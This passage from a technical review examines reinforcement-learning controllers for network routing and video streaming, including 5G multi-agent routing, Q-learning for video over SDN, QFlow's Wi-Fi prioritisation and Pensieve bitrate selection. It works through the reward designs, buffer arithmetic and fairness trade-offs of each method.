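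Other designers split the work among several learners. Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for 5G Routing under Side Constraints*, trained six, one for each type of service, such as video streaming or augmented reality. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as Tao and colleagues' routers did. PPO also limits how much each update can change those probabilities. Each learner plans a route on a copy of the network's state and then tries to reserve the capacity. If another learner has taken it in the meantime, the request fails.

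On a simulated 5G network with traffic based on data from Montreal, the six learners accepted 98.5% of requests, compared with 97.8% for a single PPO learner, and trained in 30% less time. Most failures occurred when every possible next hop would have exceeded a capacity or delay limit. Augmented reality, which needs high bandwidth and low delay, was among the services that failed most often.

Racedo and colleagues included no method without learning in their comparison, arguing that a fixed or periodically updated scheme could not adapt in real time. But a shortest-path search over the links with enough spare capacity, rerun for each request, would also adapt and would have been a natural baseline. *An Overlay Multicast Routing Method Based on Network Situational Awareness* also divides the task of delivering one stream to many receivers. One learner sets the order of the receivers, and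 a separate learner for each receiver finds its route. In simulations, the method improved on existing ones in delay, loss and bandwidth use.

Goteti and Reddy compared the two families of methods directly in emulation. Compared with tabular Q-learning, their policy-gradient learner had about 7.4% higher throughput, 19.5% lower round-trip time and less than half the packet loss. But it ran second and started from what the Q-learner had learned, so the gain may partly reflect the extra training. Both learners received a fixed reward for delivering a packet and a fixed penalty for failing, so the reward did not directly favor fast paths over slow ones. The comparison with Dijkstra's algorithm is even less useful. Dijkstra's algorithm reached about 1 gigabit per second and the learners about 40, a gap more likely due to how the methods ran on the emulated switches than to a better choice of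 path.

Value-based methods such as deep Q-networks are not the obvious choice for routing. Of the twelve earlier deep-learning methods that Casas-Velasco and colleagues listed in 2021, six were value-based and six were actor-critic methods, which train one neural network to choose actions and another to judge them. Nearly all the methods that set link weights were actor-critic, because a weight can take any value in a range, while a deep Q-network needs a list of actions to compare. Deep Q-networks still suit a choice among a few paths, and they can reuse old experience, which helps when each trial on a real network takes seconds. PPO, an actor-critic method, learns mainly from recent experience, so it needs more trials, but it avoids most of the off-policy learning that can make a deep Q-network diverge.

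## Three ways to let Q-learning route video traffic

Most of the routing methods described so far treat video like any other flow. But viewers notice delay and packet loss only through the stalls and blurred pictures they cause, and a playback buffer can hide a bad path for several seconds. Researchers have built three kinds of controllers specifically for video, which differ in how much they leave to the learner. One learns when to move a video to another path, one learns the path itself, and one learns which response or routing algorithm to pick from a short list.

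### How long a buffer lasts on a slow path

Al Jameel, Kanakis and colleagues (2022), in *A reinforcement learning based routing for real time multimedia traffic transmission*, streamed a video over emulated networks in 4-second segments at five bitrates from 260 to 2,998 kilobits per second. Under heavy load, video throughput on the shortest paths fell below 1 megabit per second. On the largest network, throughput on the learned paths reached 4 megabits per second.

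At the top bitrate, a 4-second segment is about 12 megabits. It downloads in 3 seconds over a path that carries 4 megabits per second and in 12 seconds over one that carries 1. If the player has 8 seconds of video buffered when it starts the download on the slower path, the picture freezes for 4 seconds.

The controller can shorten the stall by moving the flow to the fast path during the download. The table is based on the assumption that throughput rises immediately after the move.

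| Seconds on the slow path | Segment arrives after | Stall with 8 s buffered | Stall with 4 s buffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 s | none | none |
| 5 | 6.75 s | none | 2.75 s |
| 10 | 10.5 s | 2.5 s | 6.5 s |
| 12 (the whole segment) | 12 s | 4 s | 8 s |

With 8 seconds of video buffered, the controller has about 6.7 seconds to detect the slowdown and move the flow, but with 4 seconds, as in live video, it has 1.3 seconds. Al Jameel and colleagues' controller refreshed its measurements every 10 seconds on the smallest network and every 20 on the largest. Even if it acted on each measurement immediately, it would meet the 6.7-second deadline only two times in three on the smallest network and one time in three on the largest.

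The player can also limit the damage. After one slow download, it can request the 260-kilobit-per-second version of the next segment, which arrives in about a second even on the slow path. The buffer then refills, but the picture is blurry.

### Learning when to re-route

Layered video makes a slow path less harmful. The encoder splits each segment into a base layer, which a player can show on its own, and further layers that add quality but only work with the base. The controller can send the layers over different paths. *An Innovative Reinforcement Learning-based Framework for Quality of Service Provisioning* (Al-Jawad, Comsa and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier systems without learning that moved the base layer to a better path when quality fell and left the other layers on the shortest path.

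*Learning-based approach for layered adaptive video streaming over SDN* (Uzakgider, Cetinkaya and Sayit, 2015) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to re-route flows and when to change the video's bitrate. It is designed to keep packet loss, quality changes and controller overhead low. In tests, the method did significantly better than ordinary internet routing and a greedy method on quality of experience and network cost. Al-Jawad and colleagues pointed out that the tests did not cover large, complex networks.

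Q-learning's estimate of future rewards is useful here, whereas RSIR and DRSIR chose paths whose costs the controller already knew. Suppose the penalty is 3 units for moving a flow and 1 unit per step, in lost packets, for leaving it on a congested path. The controller should leave the flow in place if congestion usually clears after two steps, but move it at once if congestion usually lasts ten. The current measurements may be identical in both cases, so the controller needs to learn from experience how long congestion usually lasts.

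Here the learner errs by moving traffic too late or unnecessarily. Suppose the 12-megabit segment has a 4-megabit base layer and 8 megabits of extra quality, and the learner wrongly leaves the video on the 1-megabit path. The base layer arrives after 4 seconds, which brings the buffer back to 8 seconds. If the player then skips the extra layer, the viewer gets a blurrier picture for 4 seconds instead of a 4-second stall.

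Moving the base layer instead is worse. If the controller puts it on a path that carries only 0.4 megabits per second, the layer takes 10 seconds to arrive and the picture freezes for 2 seconds. The extra layer may arrive early on a fast path, but the player cannot show it without the base layer.

A controller that routes layers separately also has to know which flow carries which layer. *An SDN-assisted System Design for Improving Performance of SVC-DASH* (Cetinkaya, Ozveren and Sayit) presents a way for the controller to learn this without communicating with the players or the server. *SDN Assisted Codec, Path and Quality Selection for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (Shokri Kalan and Sayit, 2021) describes a later system in which the controller chooses the codec and the quality as well as the path, based on estimated packet loss.

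The main limit here is that few providers use layered video. Liu, Jiang and colleagues noted in *Grad* that adaptive streaming mostly uses single-layer encoding. Layered video also needs more bits for the same picture quality because the layers add overhead.

### Learning the path

Al Jameel and colleagues worked with ordinary single-layer video and had the learner build the whole path. As in RSIR, the state is a switch and the action is the next switch. The reward is a cost to minimise:

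$$R = 0.111\,\frac{1}{B} + 0.149\,D + 0.589\,L + 0.151\,J$$

Here B is a link's free bandwidth, D its delay, L its loss rate and J its jitter, the change in delay between two measurements. The controller first rescales the four quantities to a common range. The weights come from an earlier model of how much each quantity affects viewers.

When a viewer requests a video, the learner starts with a table of zeros and makes 300 trips from the video's source switch to the viewer's switch. It takes a random hop with probability 0.8 and otherwise the hop with the lowest Q-value. The learning rate is 0.9, and the update has no discount factor, so later hops count in full. The learner uses only stored measurements for these trips, as RSIR did, and the controller installs only the final path.

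The largest network has 48 links, so the table has 96 entries, one for each direction of each link. Three hundred trips are very likely enough to get such a small table right. The learner should then match Dijkstra's algorithm, so a bad path would probably come from the cost formula or from old measurements.

The formula could easily favor a nearly full link over one with slight packet loss. Suppose the rescaling sets the best measured value of each metric to 0 and the worst to 1. A link with no loss, no jitter and the lowest delay but the least free bandwidth in the network costs 0.111. A link with plenty of free bandwidth, the same delay and jitter, and a fifth of the worst measured loss costs 0.2 × 0.589 = 0.118. If the first link is nearly full and the worst link in the network loses 0.05% of its traffic, the learner would send a 3-megabit video over the nearly full link to avoid one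 that loses one packet in 10,000.

The loss measurement may also miss congestion. It compares the bytes that left one switch with the bytes that reached the next, but a full queue drops packets before they leave the switch. Unless the switch counts those packets as sent, the loss term, which has the largest weight, would stay near zero on a congested link.

#### Results against shortest-path routing

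The researchers ran three networks in Mininet: Abilene (12 switches, 20 links), GÉANT (23 switches, 37 links) and CERNET (36 switches, 48 links). They streamed a five-minute animated film alongside UDP background traffic and compared their method with OSPF. They then rebuilt the received video from captured packets and scored it frame by frame against the original, using SSIM (structural similarity, up to 1) and VMAF (Netflix's score, up to 100).

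Under light background traffic, video sent over the learned paths averaged 0.98 on SSIM and 93 on VMAF. Video routed by OSPF scored about as well on Abilene but only between fair and good on the two larger networks, GÉANT and CERNET. OSPF's video throughput dropped after about 50 seconds and stayed at 2.8 megabits per second, slightly below the top bitrate, while throughput on the learned paths stayed above 3.5. Under heavy traffic, picture quality on the learned paths was excellent on GÉANT and good on the other two networks. With OSPF, it was fair on Abilene and bad on GÉANT and CERNET.

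The loss figures are for the background traffic, not the video. The table shows packets lost between two pairs of hosts in each network, out of 127,551 sent under light traffic and 178,572 under heavy traffic.

| Network | OSPF, light | Learned, light | OSPF, heavy | Learned, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, pair 1 | 39 | 45 | 1,176 | 826 |
| Abilene, pair 2 | 73 | 41 | 193 | 123 |
| GÉANT, pair 1 | 84 | 29 | 1,264 | 100 |
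| GÉANT, pair 2 | 117 | 1 | 1,809 | 122 |
| CERNET, pair 1 | 128 | 28 | 196 | 146 |
| CERNET, pair 2 | 57 | 51 | 641 | 297 |

The learned paths lost fewer packets than OSPF's in every case but one. OSPF lost only about 1% of packets at worst, yet its video throughput collapsed. This is probably because the video travels over TCP, which slows down when it loses packets, while the UDP traffic keeps its rate and takes the capacity. OSPF had lower jitter for most pairs on the two smaller networks, but by at most 0.02 milliseconds, which is irrelevant to a player with seconds of video in its buffer.

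OSPF ignores load, so this comparison shows that avoiding busy links helps video, but not that learning does. SSIM and VMAF are averages over frames, so neither would count a 4-second freeze. *An intelligent routing approach for multimedia traffic transmission over SDN* (Al Jameel, Kanakis and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same method, also reported fewer quality switches, a measure closer to what a viewer notices.

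The effect of a wrong path on the viewer depends on when the path becomes slow. If it is slow from the start, the player measures 1 megabit per second and never requests more. The viewer probably has no stalls but gets at most a third of the top bitrate, for up to 75 segments if the flow is never moved. If the path becomes congested later, the viewer has the 4-second stall and then the poor picture. Al Jameel and colleagues expected their learner to react quickly to congestion and suggest another path, but the published algorithm runs once per video transmission.

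### Learning which response to apply

*LearnQoS* (Al-Jawad, Shah and colleagues, 2018) leaves less of the decision to the learner. An operator sets targets for the service, and the controller acts to meet them. The learner can do nothing, lower the rate, raise the rate or re-route. The researchers compared the system with default SDN forwarding on picture quality, throughput and packet loss.

Al-Jawad (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Policy-Based Network Management with End-to-End QoS Solution in Software Defined Networking*, tested re-routing and rate limiting separately, without the learner. He measured PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares a received picture with the original in decibels. Re-routing gave 50.52 dB, rate limiting gave 50.45 dB and default forwarding gave 15.39 dB. On the scale Al-Jawad's group uses, 45 dB or more is excellent and less than 18.7 dB is bad.

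In that test it hardly mattered which response the controller chose, as long as it did something. A learner would be more useful when only one response works, for example when re-routing cannot help because every other path is full.

Setting the wrong rate limit can do much less harm than choosing the wrong path. Suppose a video shares a 4-megabit link with background traffic that the controller limits to 1 megabit per second. The video gets 3 megabits per second, each segment takes 4 seconds to download, and the buffer stays at 8 seconds. If the learner wrongly raises the limit to 2 megabits per second, each segment takes 6 seconds and the buffer loses 2 seconds per segment. A stall begins only after 16 seconds, so a learner that measures every 10 or 15 seconds has at least one chance to undo the mistake. Wrongly moving the video to the 1-megabit path causes a stall after 8 seconds.

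In *Adapting reinforcement learning for multimedia transmission on SDN*, Rego, Sendra and Garcia also gave the learner a few predefined OpenFlow actions and reported better picture quality and lower loss.

### Learning which routing algorithm to apply

In Al-Jawad and colleagues' 2021 system, the learner chooses one of four existing routing algorithms and the controller applies it to all live HD video flows:

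- minimum hop takes the path with the fewest links;
- widest shortest path takes the shortest path with enough room and breaks ties by free bandwidth;
- shortest widest path takes the path with the most free bandwidth and breaks ties by length;
- minimum interference routing (MIRA) avoids links that traffic between other pairs of switches will need.

The group had earlier found that none of the four was best in all conditions. All other traffic always uses MIRA. The controller refuses a new flow if no path has room for it.

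The state consists of the size of the network (small, medium or large), the load (low, medium or high) and three yes-or-no values for whether all HD flows meet their targets for throughput, loss and refusals. That makes 72 states and 288 table entries, of which only 32 apply to one network at one load. Including the load fixes a weakness of QR-SDN, which had to overwrite what it had learned whenever demand changed.

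The yes-or-no values are crude, because one flow slightly below target counts the same as every flow missing it. The throughput value may hardly have changed, because the target was 658 kilobits per second and the average HD throughput did not exceed 653 in any test. At least one flow therefore usually missed the target.

The reward gives each type of traffic three scores of at most 1: measured throughput divided by the target, allowed loss divided by measured loss, and allowed refusals divided by measured refusals. HD video, which is allowed 1% loss and 25% refusals, counts for 63% of the total.

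With these ratios, the learner can gain by turning viewers away. Cutting HD loss from 4% to 2% raises the loss score from 0.25 to 0.5, while raising refusals from 50% to 60% lowers the refusal score only from 0.5 to 0.42. The learner would therefore refuse more viewers to reduce loss.

#### The experiment

The researchers trained the learner for 25 hours (60 runs of 25 minutes) on each combination of network and load, with exploration at its maximum. They then compared it with each of the four algorithms alone, averaging five runs. Every link carried 1 megabit per second and each HD video needed 665 kilobits per second, so no link could carry two. The videos had a constant bitrate and could not adapt. The table shows the estimated PSNR of the HD video in decibels. "Best fixed" is the best of the four algorithms at that load.

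| Network | Low: best fixed | Low: learned | Medium: best fixed | Medium: learned | High: best fixed | High: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetNet (7 switches, 8 links) | 60 | 66 | 55.9 | 60 | 31.1 | 33.4 |
| Sprint (11 switches, 18 links) | 57.7 | 52 | 28.3 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 46 |
| AT&T (25 switches, 56 links) | 27.8 | 39.4 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 21.6 | 29.4 |

At low load on the two smaller networks, almost any method gives excellent picture quality. The learned system's large gains are on Sprint at medium and high load and on AT&T at every load. On Sprint at medium load, it lost 0.33% of HD packets, compared with 3.83% for the best fixed algorithm.

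These gains are too large to come only from picking the right algorithm for each network and load, since a learner that did only that would match the "best fixed" column rather than beat it by 20 decibels. Al-Jawad and colleagues point out that their system also re-routes the running videos at every measurement, while the fixed algorithms could not react to new flows in the same way. They did not test re-applying a single fixed algorithm at every measurement, which would have shown how much the learned choice adds.

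The PSNR figures also cover only the videos the controller accepted. On GetNet at high load, all the methods refused about 22 of 32 HD videos, or 69%, against a target of 25%. On AT&T, the learned system refused more HD videos than the fixed algorithms did, so its picture quality was better partly because it turned more viewers away.

A wrong choice affects every HD video in the network until the next decision, which comes 15 seconds later on the two smaller networks and 45 seconds later on the largest. In the buffer example, suppose the wrong algorithm puts a video on the 1-megabit path and the player can't lower its bitrate. With 8 seconds buffered, the viewer has 5.25 seconds of stalls if the mistake lasts 15 seconds and almost 26 if it lasts 45. An adaptive player would have the first stall, which lasts 4 seconds, and then show a poor picture.

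#### Re-routing interrupts the video

Moving a video to a better route can also interrupt it. *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning-Driven Digital Twin for Optimised Multimedia Traffic Management* (2025), by Al-Jawad, Yaqoob and colleagues, reported that periodic re-routing in their earlier system had often interrupted videos and significantly harmed viewers' experience. The 2021 results had not shown this, perhaps because estimated PSNR measures picture quality but not pauses. With a decision every 15 seconds, a five-minute video has about 20 chances of being interrupted. The 2021 reward did not penalise moving a flow, whereas Uzakgider and colleagues had accounted for the extra work for the controller in 2015.

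The group's solution was to leave the videos on their existing paths. In *LearnSDN* (Al-Jawad, Comsa and colleagues, 2022), the learner chooses the routing algorithm only for background traffic. The 2025 system, AIMTWIN, does the same and keeps HD video on its widest shortest path. It also lets the learner try out a routing strategy on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, before the controller applies it. Quality was consistently excellent on GetNet and Sprint. The tests did not include AT&T, where the 2021 system had its worst results.

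AIMTWIN also learned from little experience. It updated its table once per 25-minute run, for 60 runs. The table has 32 entries, one for each of the four actions under each of the eight combinations of the yes-or-no values, so each entry got fewer than two updates on average. At the learning rate of 0.1, two updates leave 81% of the starting value in place. The ranking of the four algorithms may still be right, but a single unusual run could easily change it.

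With this design, a wrong choice affects the viewer only indirectly. It may send background traffic onto a link that a video uses, crowding the link and slowing the video as in the rate example. But if the video's own path fails or fills up, the video stays on that path unless the controller has a separate rule for that case.

### What a short menu prevents and what it gives up

A learner that chooses among existing algorithms cannot send packets in a loop or into a dead end, because each algorithm produces a complete path. An operator can test four algorithms in advance, but not the millions of arrangements in a QR-SDN table. The learner's own table also stays small as the number of flows grows.

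But a routing algorithm on the menu may be safe in one network and harmful in another. On AT&T at high load, shortest widest path alone gave a PSNR of 16.5, which is bad on the group's scale. A learner exploring on a live network would sometimes choose it, affecting every HD viewer at once. Testing each algorithm separately also doesn't reveal the interruptions caused by switching between them. A menu limits the learner's choices but not the resulting load, whereas later researchers put explicit safety limits on learned load balancing.

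The menu also leaves out any arrangement that none of its algorithms would produce. In the QR-SDN example, flow A needs 3 megabits per second, flows B and C need 2 each, and the two paths carry 3 and 4. If the flows arrive in alphabetical order, widest shortest path puts A on the 4-megabit path because it has more room. B then goes on the other path, which leaves 1 megabit per second on each, too little for C. Shortest widest path makes the same choices. Minimum hop cannot distinguish the paths, because both have two links, and MIRA has no other pairs of switches to protect. The controller would probably refuse C, although all three flows fit with A on the 3-megabit path and B and C on the other. QR-SDN can find that arrangement, but it has to try bad ones on live traffic first.

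## QFlow and ORL-SDN: dividing capacity among competing video players

Re-routing helps only where the network has a second path. In a home or café, all the viewers' traffic reaches them over the same Wi-Fi link, so the controller can only decide who gets better service there. *QFlow* (Bhattacharyya, Bura and colleagues, 2019) uses a Q-learner to make that decision for YouTube sessions. The earlier *ORL-SDN* (Bentaleb, Begen and Zimmermann, 2018) is designed for larger audiences, and its learner picks one bitrate for a whole group of players.

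### Two queues at the access point

QFlow's Wi-Fi access point keeps two queues for video. In the training simulator, the high-priority queue carried 11 megabits per second and the low-priority queue 4.3. Every 10 seconds, the controller chooses two of the six players for the high-priority queue and puts the other four in the low-priority queue.

If the players in a queue share its capacity equally, each gets 5.5 megabits per second in the high-priority queue and about 1.1 in the other. For a video of 2.9 megabits per second, which was typical in the simulator, 10 seconds in the high-priority queue add about 9 seconds of video to the player's buffer, and 10 seconds in the other queue remove about 6.

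The state has three numbers for each player: the seconds of video in its buffer, the number of stalls so far and its current QoE. A program on the viewer's device reads the first two from the YouTube player, calculates the third and sends all three to the controller. This gives the controller the buffer levels, which a switch's counters don't record. The action is one of the 15 ways to choose two players from six, and the reward is the average QoE of all six afterwards.

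The reward is based on the Delivery Quality Score, which runs from 1 to 5. Its designers validated it with 183 videos and 53 people. A session starts at 5, and longer stalls lower the score more. The score recovers when playback resumes, but more slowly after each new stall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues held the resolution constant, so in their tests the score depended only on stalls.

### Learning with and without a model

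QFlow's first learner is a Double DQN with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. It is model-free, meaning it learns Q-values without estimating the transition probabilities. The discount factor is 0.9999, so a reward 1,000 decisions away, almost three hours later, still counts for 90% of its value. In QFlow, a player that gets priority now needs it less a minute later, whereas in DRSIR, choosing a path for one pair of switches had no effect on the next choice.

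The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over a million steps. At 10 seconds per step, this would have taken 116 days on a real access point, and service would have been nearly random for much of that time. The researchers therefore trained the learner in a simulator of the players, their videos and the two queues. The learner could then continue learning on the real system.

The second learner is model-based, meaning that it estimates the transition probabilities from recorded data and then computes the best policy from them. The data came from 10 hours on the real equipment under several ways of assigning players to queues. The researchers rounded each player's state to one of 945 combinations of buffer, stalls and QoE, and counted which states followed with and without priority. Ten hours with six players give about 21,600 transitions, an average of 11 for each combination of state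 and queue, and the rare states probably had far fewer.

Six players have about 7 × 10¹⁷ joint states, so the researchers kept only the frequent ones and replaced every other state with the nearest frequent one. They also assumed that a player's next state depends only on its own state and queue. This is an approximation, because players in the same queue share its bandwidth. For example, if three players in the low-priority queue have full buffers and stop downloading, the fourth gets the whole 4.3 megabits per second.

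### Results on six YouTube sessions

The testbed was a commercial Wi-Fi router and three small computers, each running two YouTube sessions. The researchers compared the learned policies with four others:

- one shared queue with all the capacity;
- priority for each player in turn;
- priority for the two players with the least video in their buffers ("greedy buffer");
- priority for the players that would raise expected QoE most in the next 10 seconds ("reward greedy").

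| Share of time | Model-based | Model-free | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player had a perfect score of 5 | almost 90% | 85% | about 65% |
| All six players had a 5 at once | 55% | 40% | about 5% |

With one shared queue, a player had a perfect score only about half the time. When the number of players varied between four and six, all the policies did well with few players, but only the learned ones did well throughout. A policy trained for six players could also serve fewer if the empty places were filled with imaginary players that had high scores and full buffers.

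Bhattacharyya and colleagues later extended the tests to nine players, some with strong signals and some with weak ones. Players with weak signals occupy the channel longer for each packet, so the researchers gave them a separate pair of queues. The learned policies gave a perfect score about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for both the shared queue and turn-taking.

These results are better evidence for learning than most of the routing comparisons, because they compare it with greedy buffer, a sensible rule that also reacts to the players' states. But the tests took place in a laboratory, and every player was a YouTube session at a constant resolution.

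### One threshold per stall count

Members of the same group later showed that the neural network was unnecessary. In *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Media Streaming at the Wireless Edge*, Bura, Bobbili and colleagues (2024) first replaced the limit of two priority places with a penalty for using one. Each player then has its own small decision problem, which is whether priority is worth the penalty now. The researchers proved that the best policy, for a given number of stalls, is to give the player priority only when its buffer is at or below a threshold.

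A single artificial neuron can represent this rule. With x for the buffer level and f(y) for the threshold after y stalls, the probability of priority is

$$P(\text{priority}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(y) - x)}}$$

If the threshold is 8 and the buffer holds 6, the probability of priority is 88%. If the buffer holds 10, it is 12%. The researchers adjusted the price until two players on average had priority, then ranked the players by the learned values so that exactly two got it each time.

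In simulation, this single-player approach performed about as well as PPO, a policy-gradient method, applied to all six players together, and it learned about four times as fast. In more than 50 hours of streaming on the same kind of testbed as QFlow, the learned policies scored over 30% higher than one shared queue. Greedy buffer did reasonably well but scored lower than the learned policies. On a connection with 10% packet loss and 20 milliseconds of added delay, greedy buffer's QoE was over 20% lower than the ranking rule's.

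The learned rule takes past stalls into account, and Bura and colleagues attributed greedy buffer's shortfall to the fact that it ignores them. At least part of the gain from learning therefore came from treating two players with the same buffer differently because one had stalled more often.

### How an average can starve a player

Bhattacharyya and colleagues objected to the greedy buffer policy because it might promote players that have stalled several times and "can never recover high QoE". Helping such a player is wasteful when the reward is based on the average, though the viewer might still value the help.

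Suppose two players, X and Y, share a link of 4 megabits per second, and each video needs 3. The controller can always give X 3 and Y 1, or it can give each of them 2. In the first case, X never stalls and Y stalls most of the time. In the second, both stall about a third of the time. The scores in the table are invented to follow the pattern of a measure that drops quickly with repeated stalls.

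| Arrangement | X's score | Y's score | Average | Average minus 0.3 × the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always has priority | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A learner rewarded for the average starves Y. The last column subtracts a penalty for the difference between the scores, and the learner then chooses equal shares if the penalty's weight is above 0.25. But at a weight above 0.5, the learner would gain from lowering X's score even if Y's score stayed the same, because each point taken from X lowers the average by 0.5 and the penalty by more than 0.5.

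A fairness term that rewards only the lowest score also leads to equal shares. Multiplying the two scores, a common compromise between a high total and equality, still starves Y, because 5 × 1 is more than 2 × 2.

Both viewers could do better by taking turns. If X has priority for one whole video and Y for the next, each averages 3 over time. To alternate like this, the learner needs some record of earlier videos. In Bura and colleagues' model, the buffer and the stall count return to zero when a viewer stops a video, so the controller cannot tell which player lacked priority last time.

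Under QFlow's model-free policy, all six players simultaneously had a perfect score of 5 for 40% of the time, so no player can have been below 5 for more than 60% of it. Under the model-based policy, the limit is 45%. One viewer could still have had a much worse session than the others within those limits, and the researchers did not report a measure of fairness between players.

The risk is greatest for a player that has already stalled. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warned that the reward-greedy policy might starve such players, because their scores recover slowly. Their own learners look further ahead but maximise the same average, so they have a weaker incentive to do the same.

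### When the controller cannot see the buffer

Most players do not report their buffers to the network. ORL-SDN treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the learner observes only part of the state.

Suppose a controller's counters show two players each downloading at 2 megabits per second, and both videos need 3. Each buffer then shrinks by a third of a second every second, so a player with 20 seconds buffered stalls after a minute and one with 4 seconds buffered stalls after 12 seconds. The controller should help the second player, but the counters are the same for both, so it cannot tell them apart with a plain Q-table.

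The history of observations can distinguish the two cases. Suppose both videos are encoded at 3 megabits per second and both players have been playing for 10 seconds. If the first player has received 90 megabits, it has downloaded 30 seconds of video and has 20 seconds left. If the second has received 42 megabits, it has 4 seconds left. This calculation requires the bitrate, which encryption usually hides, and it is wrong if the viewer pauses or skips ahead.

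The controller can allow for such doubts by keeping a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

where O(o | s′) is the chance of that observation in state s′. For example, a player with a full buffer pauses between downloads. Suppose the controller starts with even odds that a buffer is full or nearly empty, and that a pause shows up in 90% of intervals when it is full and 10% when it is nearly empty. After one interval without a pause, the probability that the buffer is nearly empty is 90%, provided the buffer hasn't changed much in the meantime.

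A decision based on the belief can be as good as one based on the whole history. But beliefs are continuous, so they do not fit in a Q-table without rounding. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof covers neither a table of raw observations nor a table of rounded beliefs.

QFlow is also partially observable, despite the reports from its players, because its state leaves out each video's bitrate and how much of the video remains. The researchers criticised greedy buffer for giving priority to players whose buffers are low only because their videos are ending, but QFlow's state doesn't directly identify these players either.

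### One decision for each group

ORL-SDN grew out of two earlier systems, SDNDASH and SDNHAS, which did not use its learning method. Bentaleb, Begen and colleagues (2017) designed SDNHAS to fix three problems with SDNDASH, which scaled poorly as the number of players grew, added communication overhead and ignored differences between devices. SDNHAS addressed all three by grouping players, and the controller then helped them choose bitrates.

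ORL-SDN groups players by a perceptual quality index, an estimate of how good a picture looks to the viewer. The same capacity gives different quality on different screens. If a phone and a television split 5 megabits per second equally, the picture might look excellent on the phone but poor on the television. If the phone gets 1 megabit per second and the television gets 4, both might look good.

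An online Q-learner then picks one bitrate per group. With five bitrates available, putting 20 players into four groups cuts the number of combinations from about 95 trillion to 625. ORL-SDN also uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead from a forecast, carries out the first step and then plans again. This and parallel computation are meant to speed up convergence and avoid poor choices for individual groups.

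Bentaleb and colleagues reported substantial improvements over well-known adaptation schemes in QoE, stability, fairness and bandwidth use. Those schemes normally run in each player separately, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of coordination and learning. Cofano, De Cicco and colleagues coordinated players without learning. They also aimed for equal video quality on different devices, but their controller solves an optimisation problem as the videos play, raising the lowest quality as far as possible.

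Grouping can also hide unfairness within a group. If the learner chooses 3 megabits per second for a group of televisions and one of them has a Wi-Fi connection that carries only 2, that television will keep stalling even though the group as a whole does well.

### Players that misreport or ignore guidance

QFlow depends on players reporting their state accurately. Suppose two of the six players always report an almost empty buffer and no stalls, and the learned policy gives them priority every time. Together they would get 11 of the 15.3 megabits per second. The other four would get about 1.1 each, enough to play a typical video a little over a third of the time. An app maker would have a commercial reason to send false reports, and a faulty program could send them by accident.

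The controller could check players' buffer reports against its own counters. A player that has just received 55 megabits in 10 seconds has downloaded 19 seconds of a typical video, so a report that its buffer holds one second would be suspicious.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed an auction instead. A program on each device bids for priority every 10 seconds, and the two highest bidders win and pay the third-highest bid. If the bids are 9, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cents, the winners pay 4 each. If priority is worth only 4 cents to a player, it could win by bidding 8, but it would then pay 7. A player to which priority is worth 7 cents gains nothing by bidding 5, because it would still pay 4. Each player therefore does best to bid what priority is worth to it.

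In tests, the auction gave a perfect score 87% of the time, about the same as the learned policies. The researchers estimated that it would cost a user a few tens of dollars per month. Their analysis assumes so many bidders that no single player affects the others much. With only six players, however, one player's win can push another towards a stall and change its next bid. The auction is also still biased against players that have already stalled. Priority raises their scores only slowly, so they would probably bid little.

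SDNHAS and ORL-SDN also depend on players because a bitrate recommendation works only if the player follows it. On the 4-megabit link in Akhshabi and colleagues' example, a controller could recommend 2.5 megabits per second to one player and 1 to the other. If the second player also takes 2.5, the two videos need 5 megabits per second, and even the player that followed its recommendation may stall.

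Cofano and colleagues compared this kind of guidance with reserving a slice of bandwidth for each video. With slices of 2.75 and 1.25 megabits per second, a player that requests too much slows only its own download. An ordinary player on the smaller slice would measure 1.25 and probably choose 1 megabit per second without any advice. The controller still needs information about what each device can display to choose the right slices.

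QFlow's queues also work without the player's cooperation, but they could make an adaptive player's bitrate unstable. In the simulated setup, a player's share would jump from 1.1 to 5.5 megabits per second with priority and fall back 10 seconds later. A player that follows its measured throughput would raise its bitrate and then lower it, and the viewer would see the quality switches that Akhshabi and colleagues observed. With the resolution held constant, QFlow's score would not reflect these switches. Bura and colleagues noted that their model could include the bitrate in both the actions and the cost, but they forced every session to 1080p in their tests.

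## Pensieve and Puffer: learned bitrate choice tested on real viewers

Pensieve is a neural network that chooses bitrates for one video player at a time, over whatever path the network provides. Puffer is a public website where Stanford researchers compared Pensieve with other ways of choosing bitrates. Neither uses an SDN controller, but the Puffer trial is relevant to learned routing because it tested learned bitrate choice on tens of thousands of real viewers, whereas tests of learned SDN routing have mostly run on emulated networks with no viewers.

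### Q-learning inside the player

The early learned players used Q-tables. Claeys and colleagues published one in 2014 that adapted to the network conditions it measured. In a later player from the same group, by van der Hooft and colleagues, the learner tuned an existing bitrate rule instead of picking bitrates itself. Each of its four actions set the buffer size and the thresholds at which the rule raised or lowered the quality. The reward was a weighted estimate of the viewer's rating minus a weighted average of the buffer level. On a steady connection, a large buffer adds little to the rating, so the learner should shrink it, which suits live television. In simulation, the average buffer was 8.3% smaller than with existing methods, at a similar QoE.

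Q-learning players that use tables learn slowly. Karagkioules, Paschos and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming in Mobile Networks via Online Learning* that Q-learning players take a long time to adapt to a connection or video unlike those they trained on. A table also can't easily include the earlier measurements that distinguish a steady connection from a fluctuating one, because eight measurements sorted into ten levels each already give 100 million combinations.

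Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, built a tabular Q-learner modelled on a recent player of this kind, with a single past throughput measurement in its state. Its average QoE differed from Pensieve's by 46.3% on recorded 3G connections.

### How Pensieve learns

After each download, Pensieve's neural network receives:

- the throughput and download time of each of the last eight segments;
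- the size of the next segment at every available bitrate;
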